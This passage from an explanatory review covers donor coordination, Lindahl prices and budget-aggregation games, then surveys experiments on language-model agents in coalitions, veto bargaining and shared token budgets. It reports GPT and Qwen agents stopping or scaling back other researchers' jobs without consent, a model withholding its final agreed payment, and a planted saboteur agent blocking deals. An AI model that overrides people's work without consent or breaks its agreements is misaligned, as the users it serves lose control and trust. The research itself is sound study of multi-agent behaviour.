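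Brandt and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists and that only one distribution of the money is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, donors give only to their critical charities, the ones that are furthest behind relative to what the donor wants for them. Any other distribution of the same total gives less to some charity, and at least one donor loses because that charity is critical for them. The equilibrium is therefore efficient even though the donors don't negotiate.

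The same distribution maximizes the Nash product weighted by contributions, or equivalently

900·log(u1) + 100·log(u2).

If each charity starts with $250, moving $1 from D to the other three in equal parts raises donor 1's utility by 1/750 of its value, which adds 900/750 = 1.2 to the sum. It also lowers donor 2's utility by 1/250 of its value, which subtracts 100/250 = 0.4. The move raises the sum because donor 1's critical charities receive $750, less than the $900 it contributed. When D receives $100 and the others $300 each, each donor's critical charities receive exactly what that donor gave, so the gain and loss from moving another dollar are both 1 and the sum can't rise further.

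The general proof uses the same comparison. If an efficient distribution is not an equilibrium, the donors can be split into two groups. The first group's critical charities receive less than that group contributed, while the charities critical only for the second group receive more than the second group contributed. Moving a little money from the overfunded charities to the underfunded ones raises the weighted sum. No move can raise the sum at its maximum, so the distribution that maximizes it must be an equilibrium.

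### Reaching the equilibrium one gift at a time

The donors do not need an organizer if they can see what the charities receive and take turns adjusting their gifts. Suppose donor 2 goes first and gives $50 each to C and D. Donor 1 then gives about $317 each to A and B and $267 to C, so that all three have about $317. Donor 2 moves its $50 from C to D, and donor 1 moves about $17 from each of A and B to C, which brings them to the equilibrium. Brandt and colleagues prove that such adjustments always converge to the equilibrium, as long as no donor has to wait more than a fixed number of rounds for another turn.

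Coordination can make a large difference to small charities. In another of their examples, ten donors each have $30. They all support the same charity for a common disease, and each also supports a different charity for a rare disease. Each donor wants the common-disease charity to receive twice as much as the rare-disease one. If each donor splits its own gift two to one, the common-disease charity gets $200 and each rare-disease charity gets $10. In equilibrium, the common-disease charity gets $50 and each rare-disease charity gets $25, which is the ratio every donor wanted.

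If an organizer calculates the equilibrium from the donors' reports, no group of donors can gain by misreporting its preferences or contributing less. Contributing more always makes a donor better off. It also never reduces the amount any charity receives, so charities can spend early gifts without waiting for later ones.

The guarantee does not cover a donor who hides money and gives it later. If donor 1 initially pledges nothing, donor 2 splits its $100 between C and D. Donor 1 can then reveal its $900 and raise A, B and C to $317 each, more than the $300 they get in equilibrium. Donor 2 can undo this by moving all its money to D, unless C has already spent its share. The guarantee also does not cover people who would rather keep their money, since they may give too little in the hope that others will pay.

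### When separate spending is wasteful

In the running example, the agents' separate spending is also an equilibrium, but it is inefficient because both would be better off with C. If we maximize the product of their utilities with their budgets as weights, as in donor coordination, all the money goes to C.

The two cases differ because the goods in the running example are substitutes. Agent 1 gets more from a unit of money spent on A than on C, however much the agents have already spent on each, and it ignores what agent 2 would get from C. A donor with Leontief utility also ignores other donors, but rearranging the equilibrium gifts cannot help one donor without hurting another.

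If the two donors treated their charities as substitutes, so that each donor's utility was the total given to the charities they support, the only efficient plan would be to give all $1,000 to C. Both donors would then have a utility of 1,000, but A, B and D would get nothing.

When charities are weaker complements, separate spending can be inefficient, so donors again have a reason to negotiate. Brandt and colleagues give an example with two donors who have 6 each. Donor 1 supports charities A and B, donor 2 supports B and C, and each donor's utility is the product of the amounts that its two charities receive. In equilibrium, each charity gets 4 and each donor has a utility of 16. If B got 6 and the other two got 3 each, both donors would have a utility of 18. Neither donor moves more money to B on its own, because it would bear the whole cost and the other donor would get part of the benefit.

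### Different prices for different agents

Agents who treat goods as substitutes can reach the efficient plan if they pay different prices for the same good. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed this idea in 1919. In a Lindahl equilibrium, all agents choose the same plan at their own prices, and for every good the group funds, these prices add up to its cost. The running example has the following prices:

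| Good | Agent 1's price | Agent 2's price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At these prices, A and C give agent 1 the same utility for its money, and B and C do the same for agent 2. Both agents are therefore willing to spend their entire budgets on C, and each can afford exactly two units. The group does not fund A or B because the agents' combined payments for either good would not cover its cost of 1.

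Such a plan is always stable when money is the only resource and nobody dislikes a good. If every member of a coalition prefers another plan, none of them can afford it at their own prices, or they would have chosen it. At those prices, the other plan therefore costs the members more than their combined budget. Their prices for a good never add up to more than its actual cost, so the plan's actual cost also exceeds their budget and the coalition cannot fund it.

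The prices are a short proof that a plan is stable, even though checking an arbitrary plan for stability is hard. The argument still works if goods have different costs, so it covers the Chicago model. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the areas' utilities, weighted by their budgets, would give one stable bus plan, though probably not the best one for coverage or ridership. Martínez Mori and Toriello suggest using Lindahl equilibria to look for stable plans, but leave open how to extend these equilibria to games with several resources.

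Personal prices also give agents a strong reason to lie. If agent 1 claims that C is worth only slightly more than 1/3 to it, its price for C falls, and the group spends about 0.8 on A and 1.2 on C. Agent 1's true utility rises from 4/3 to almost 1.6, while agent 2 gets little more than the 0.8 it could have had alone.

### Calculating an equilibrium

*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general version of the donors' problem. In a budget-aggregation game, each agent controls an equal share of a common budget and decides how to divide that share among shared projects. Agents care only about the total each project receives. Finding an equilibrium is believed to be computationally hard for games in general, but Becker and colleagues show that it is easy in budget-aggregation games for several common types of preferences.

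With linear utilities, each agent funds its favourite project, which can be as wasteful as in the running example. With Leontief utilities, an algorithm can find the exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Brandt and colleagues had left open whether such an algorithm exists in their study of donors.

Unequal budgets make the calculation harder. Becker and colleagues split each agent into identical copies so that every copy has the same budget. The donor with $900 becomes nine copies with $100 each, and the donor with $100 becomes one. If the gifts were $901 and $99, the method would need 1,000 copies with $1 each. Whether a faster method exists for Leontief utilities with unequal budgets is an open question.

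Some combinations of preferences have no equilibrium. Suppose two agents with equal shares fund two projects. One wants the money split evenly, and the other wants it concentrated on one project, no matter which. If the totals are unequal, the first agent moves its money to even them out, and the second then shifts its own money to make them unequal again.

When an equilibrium does exist, it gives each agent at least what it could guarantee itself if the others spent their shares in the worst possible way. This is a weak guarantee, since it considers only one agent at a time. For Leontief utilities with equal shares, the 2024 paper by Brandt and colleagues shows that maximizing the Nash product also satisfies core fair share, which extends the guarantee to every group. It is the only rule that does so and also leaves no group with a reason to lie. If agents instead judge a budget by adding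 up how far each project's share is from their ideal, and there are more than two projects, no rule can be efficient, immune to lying and proportional. (A proportional rule divides the money according to the number of supporters if every agent wants to fund only one project.)

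## Language-model agents in groups: coalitions and common funds

The coalition models predict that when agents pool their money, a group that can do better alone will leave, and agents whom the others cannot do without will earn more. If some agents dislike what others want to fund, there may be no stable agreement. To test these predictions directly, researchers could give language-model agents separate budgets, let them choose partners and shared goods, and carry out whatever each coalition can afford. The closest experiments include only parts of this setup. In some, agents choose groups or vote on plans but have no money to spend. In others, they draw on a common fund but cannot take a share of it and leave. Public-goods games give each agent its own money but have no binding agreements.

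### Choosing a group

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. Each had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a group with k members is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15·k^1.3. The members share this value equally. In each round, the agents considered whether they wanted to move, and one of them could do so. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

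A grouping counts as stable here if no single agent would rather join another group or be alone. The core also rules out agents leaving together. With a standard prompt, 41.8% of 400 episodes ended in a stable grouping. A prompt that led the agents through skills, expected performance and coordination costs raised this to 73.2%.

Guo and colleagues also estimated how large a difference in value must be before agents reliably choose the better of two groups. The threshold was 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. But it marks the point at which an agent picks the worse group less than half the time, so an agent just past it may be barely better than chance. The paper's choice model implies a higher standard, with agents at the threshold choosing correctly 73% of the time.

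More seriously, the stability results conflict with the payoffs. Guo and colleagues judged whether a grouping was stable by asking the agents if they wanted to move. The stronger GPT-4 agent, for example, earns (0.68 + 0.73 + 0.76)/3 − 0.15 = 0.57 alone and 0.19 with its best partner. Every agent earns at least 0.51 alone, and no agent earns more than 0.20 in a group of two or more, so the only stable grouping is six agents on their own. Yet the episodes ended with 2.8 groups on average, which means that at most 36% of them can have ended with all six agents alone.

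The payoff difference between working alone and joining a group is more than 0.3 for every agent, well above all three thresholds, so agents who knew the payoffs should have noticed it. The agents may not have known the payoffs, because the published prompt includes a question about coordination costs but doesn't give the formula. The 73.2% figure mainly measures how consistently the agents answered, since an agent that always wanted to stay where it was would look perfectly stable in any group.

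### Votes and vetoes

Agents who cannot leave a group may still be able to block its decisions. In theory, the more a coalition needs an agent, the more that agent earns. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, proves a version of this for a game in which a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division of its surplus, and every member must agree. If a player adds more to every coalition it can join, its expected payoff rises, but by no more than the extra amount. The result requires, roughly, that players be substitutes for one another and that they always agree immediately.

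In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) studied what happens when an agent gains or loses a veto. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to maximize that group's payoff. One copy chose a plan from a menu and put it to a vote. If the plan failed, every group got a fallback payoff, the disagreement point.

In 12 games with conflicting interests, played under two message conditions, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 plans by majority vote. Each of these plans left one group worse off than the fallback. When all three agents had to agree, they passed only two plans, both of which benefited everyone. The veto protected the weakest party, as theory predicts. But every menu contained a plan that everyone would accept, and a rational proposer who expects a veto should offer such a plan.

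Later games with Qwen3-Next-80B show where agreement broke down. Before the proposer chose a plan, the agent with the most to lose could publicly request one. In one game, the menu was as follows:

| Plan | Proposer | Agent making the request | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Alternative that also benefits everyone | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

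The Nash solution is the requested plan, with gains of 10, 16 and 18. A proposer who makes the only offer can do better by proposing the alternative, since the other two still gain from it. This proposer instead tried to get 77, but the proposal was vetoed and the proposer ended up with 41.

In 60 such games, the agent making the request always asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but the proposers put one to a vote only six times. Choosing at random would have produced about 30 such offers, because two of the four plans on each menu benefited everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Proposers could have worked this out from the payoffs they already had, and both versions of the prompt reminded them that all three agents had to agree. Voters had an easier task, because each saw its own payoff next to its fallback. Across both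 versions, they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the agent that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

### When several agents can block a deal

A veto is worth less when several agents have one and all hold out. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiated projects with five issues and four options per issue. A deal needed four votes, and one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Each of the other four could block any deal unless this saboteur voted for it. Every project had at least one deal that all four would accept, but their preferences and minimum scores were private.

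The same parties negotiated 20 projects in a row, with up to 15 rounds for each. In some conditions, they scored how much they trusted one another after each project and carried the scores into the next. Some agents received only the scores, while others also received guidance on how to use them. The table shows agreement rates for two models when the agents chose their own criteria for trust. "Hard bargainers" are honest parties instructed to concede late.

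| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 47.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Scores and guidance | 47.0% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and guidance | 46.5% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth project with two hard bargainers, they rated it the least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of assessments. But trust scores without guidance did not significantly improve agreement in any condition. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents both guidance and the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the unguided agents had assessed trust. The unguided agents therefore had useful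 information but had not acted on it.

Some deals failed because an honest party voted no along with the saboteur. One agent trusted the proposer but rejected a deal worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92. Each party may have had good reason to ask for more, but if all four do so, they help the saboteur prevent a deal. Not all language models have this weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement on about 95% of projects without trust scores, although about 15% of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements gave someone less than its minimum.

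### Paying agents for what they contribute

If agents can pay one another, they can reward a partner whose help they need. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game where one agent must lose 1 to pull a lever so that the other can escape and gain 10. Without payment, neither agent pulls the lever. The Shapley value gives each agent a net gain of 4.5, so the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5.

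The prompts in this experiment told DeepSeek-V3 agents to consider whether their actions helped or harmed others, propose payments, and settle up afterwards according to what each had contributed. The agents failed to cooperate without negotiation and cooperated only some of the time with ordinary negotiation. With the full procedure, they cooperated and received payoffs close to the Shapley value. However, the Shapley value in this game is 4.5 for each agent, the same as an equal split, so we cannot tell from this game whether the agents valued their contributions or just divided the gain in half.

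The formula for settling up is based only on what an agent adds to the complete group, not on what it adds to smaller ones, so it is not the Shapley value either. In the escape game, the formula would give each agent at least 9, although the agents have only 9 to share in total.

A game with four heroes and a monster is a better test of whether payments change behaviour. Heroes earn 2 points for attacking and 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks, so each would rather attack, but the team needs all three actions. The agents concentrated on attacking under ordinary negotiation, but under the full procedure they took turns drawing the monster's attacks, and the team did better.

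None of these agents had a binding budget. In the escape game, the agent that escapes can pay out of the 10 it has just gained. If it had to pay in advance and had less than 1, it could not cover the other agent's cost of pulling the lever, and both would be stuck unless the other agent trusted it to pay later.

### One fund, several agents

The coalition models assume that a group makes the best use of its combined resources. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how close language-model agents come to this. Four to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers wanted to use 288 million tokens but had only 100 million. The agents had to infer which jobs mattered most from the researchers' messages, which described deadlines and consequences. The table shows the value of the completed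 jobs as a percentage of the best possible result.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per researcher, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per researcher, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also wasted tokens on jobs they did not finish. Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With this leader, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone.

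GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled back other researchers' jobs without their consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario. A group's total score can therefore be higher even when individual researchers have good reason to complain.

The example doesn't show whether the four researchers would leave the group, because none of them owned part of the budget. If each owned 25 million tokens, anyone whose jobs kept losing out could threaten to withdraw their tokens. The best plan for the group might then be unstable if nobody could compensate the researchers who lost out.

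In other scenarios, agents ordered food together under a spending cap or booked lodging, with payments that had to add up to the price. One user made a special request, such as paying more than an equal share so that the others could pay less. A single agent honoured these requests about twice as often as separate agents did. To the user, an ignored request looks like a broken agreement, even if no agent meant to break it. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often only after that agent had committed to the order. When the researchers blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the same episodes unchanged.

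### When contributions are voluntary

Agents who cannot make binding agreements must decide how much to contribute to a common fund without knowing whether others will contribute. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses a public-goods game in which ten players form two groups of five. Each player divides 10 tokens between itself, its group's pool and a global pool. The program doubles the tokens in each group's pool and divides them among that group's members. It multiplies the global pool by 1.5 and divides it among all ten players.

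| Where one token goes | What the contributor gets back | What all players get in total |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 1 |
| Group pool | 0.40 | 2 |
| Global pool | 0.15 | 1.5 |

If the players could make a binding agreement, they would all put everything into their group pools and end up with 20 each. Without one, players who care only about their own payoffs keep everything, whatever the others do, and each ends up with 10.

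Across 41 open-weight models, behaviour came close to the best joint outcome in only 2.4% of cases. The figure was 64% in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes. If everyone else in that game makes the maximum effort, a player can only lose by doing less, so an agreement to work hard needs no enforcement if the players expect one another to keep it.

The evidence on whether reasoning models contribute less is mixed. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning models and others on average across six games. On a scale from 0 (the group's best outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), reasoning models scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Larger models were slightly more cooperative. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman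 Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models contributed less to public goods. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a difference in one game may not show up in an average over six.

Teo's own experiment used Qwen 2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, in a game with four players and ten rounds. Each token in the common pool returned 0.4 to every player. People usually contribute about half their money at first and less over time. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not contribute less when told it was the last round. Teo concludes that they recognize the general type of game without working out what the final round implies.

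Other models do respond to the end of a game. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which models stopped cooperating in the last round, much as GPT-5.6-Sol withheld its last payment in the catering game. A non-binding agreement may therefore be more likely to break down when agents plan ahead, especially if they do not expect to meet again.

Generosity in a public-goods game is also a poor guide to how well a model manages a shared budget. Kumar and colleagues had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports using a common pool of credit. After allowing for general ability, models that had contributed more in the public-goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, though these scored higher on a separate measure of quality. Restraint was a better guide in another of the games, where players draw on a common stock to do their own part of a joint project. Models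 that took less from the stock wrote better reports on all three measures.

### Equal shares and complexity

Language models often divide gains more equally than theory predicts. People do too, perhaps partly because it is hard to work out who is in a strong position. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take turns, in that order, to propose a division of $1. A proposal passes with two votes, and if all three proposals fail, everyone gets nothing. If the talks reach the third round, Carol can keep almost everything. Alice would then get almost nothing, so in the second round she will accept a tiny share from Bob. That deal would leave Carol with nothing, so in the first round she will accept a tiny share from Alice. Alice should therefore get nearly the whole dollar.

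Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested this reasoning with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. In their versions with one, two and three rounds, the first proposer should get at least 95% of the prize. The table shows how often accepted first offers were equal splits, either among all three players or between two of them, with nothing for the third.

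| | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 22% | 52% |
| Irvine | 13% | 81% |

Most proposers in the one-round game tried to exploit the player in the weaker position, so a general commitment to fairness cannot explain the equal splits in the longer game. As the number of rounds grew, proposers became worse at identifying the weaker player, and voters began to pay attention to fairness. Offering one partner an equal split was then close to the best a proposer could do.

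Uncertainty about what a partner will accept can be enough to lead a selfish proposer to offer half. Suppose the proposer thinks the smallest share its partner will accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The partner then accepts an offer of x with probability x, leaving the proposer with 1 − x. If the proposer expects nothing after a rejection, its best offer is one half, which maximizes x(1 − x). If it expects a share d after a rejection, its best offer is (1 − d)/2, or 40% when d is 0.2.

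Some of the equal splits by language models could be hedges of this kind, since many models in the ultimatum game cited the risk of rejection as a reason for their offers. But that game has only one round, so its length cannot explain their generosity. In Liang and Xu's experiment, longer reasoning also made no significant difference to how GPT-5.2 divided the surplus, which suggests that complexity was not the main cause of that division.

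When Ali gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen agents a menu with exact payoffs, they often proposed plans that favoured themselves at another group's expense, so a general preference for equality does not fit all the evidence either.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having language-model agents play the game that Agranov and colleagues used, with one, two and three rounds. If complexity is the cause, the splits should become more equal with more rounds. They should become unequal again if the prompt states what each player can expect after a rejection. If the models follow a norm or habit of equal division, neither change should affect the splits much.
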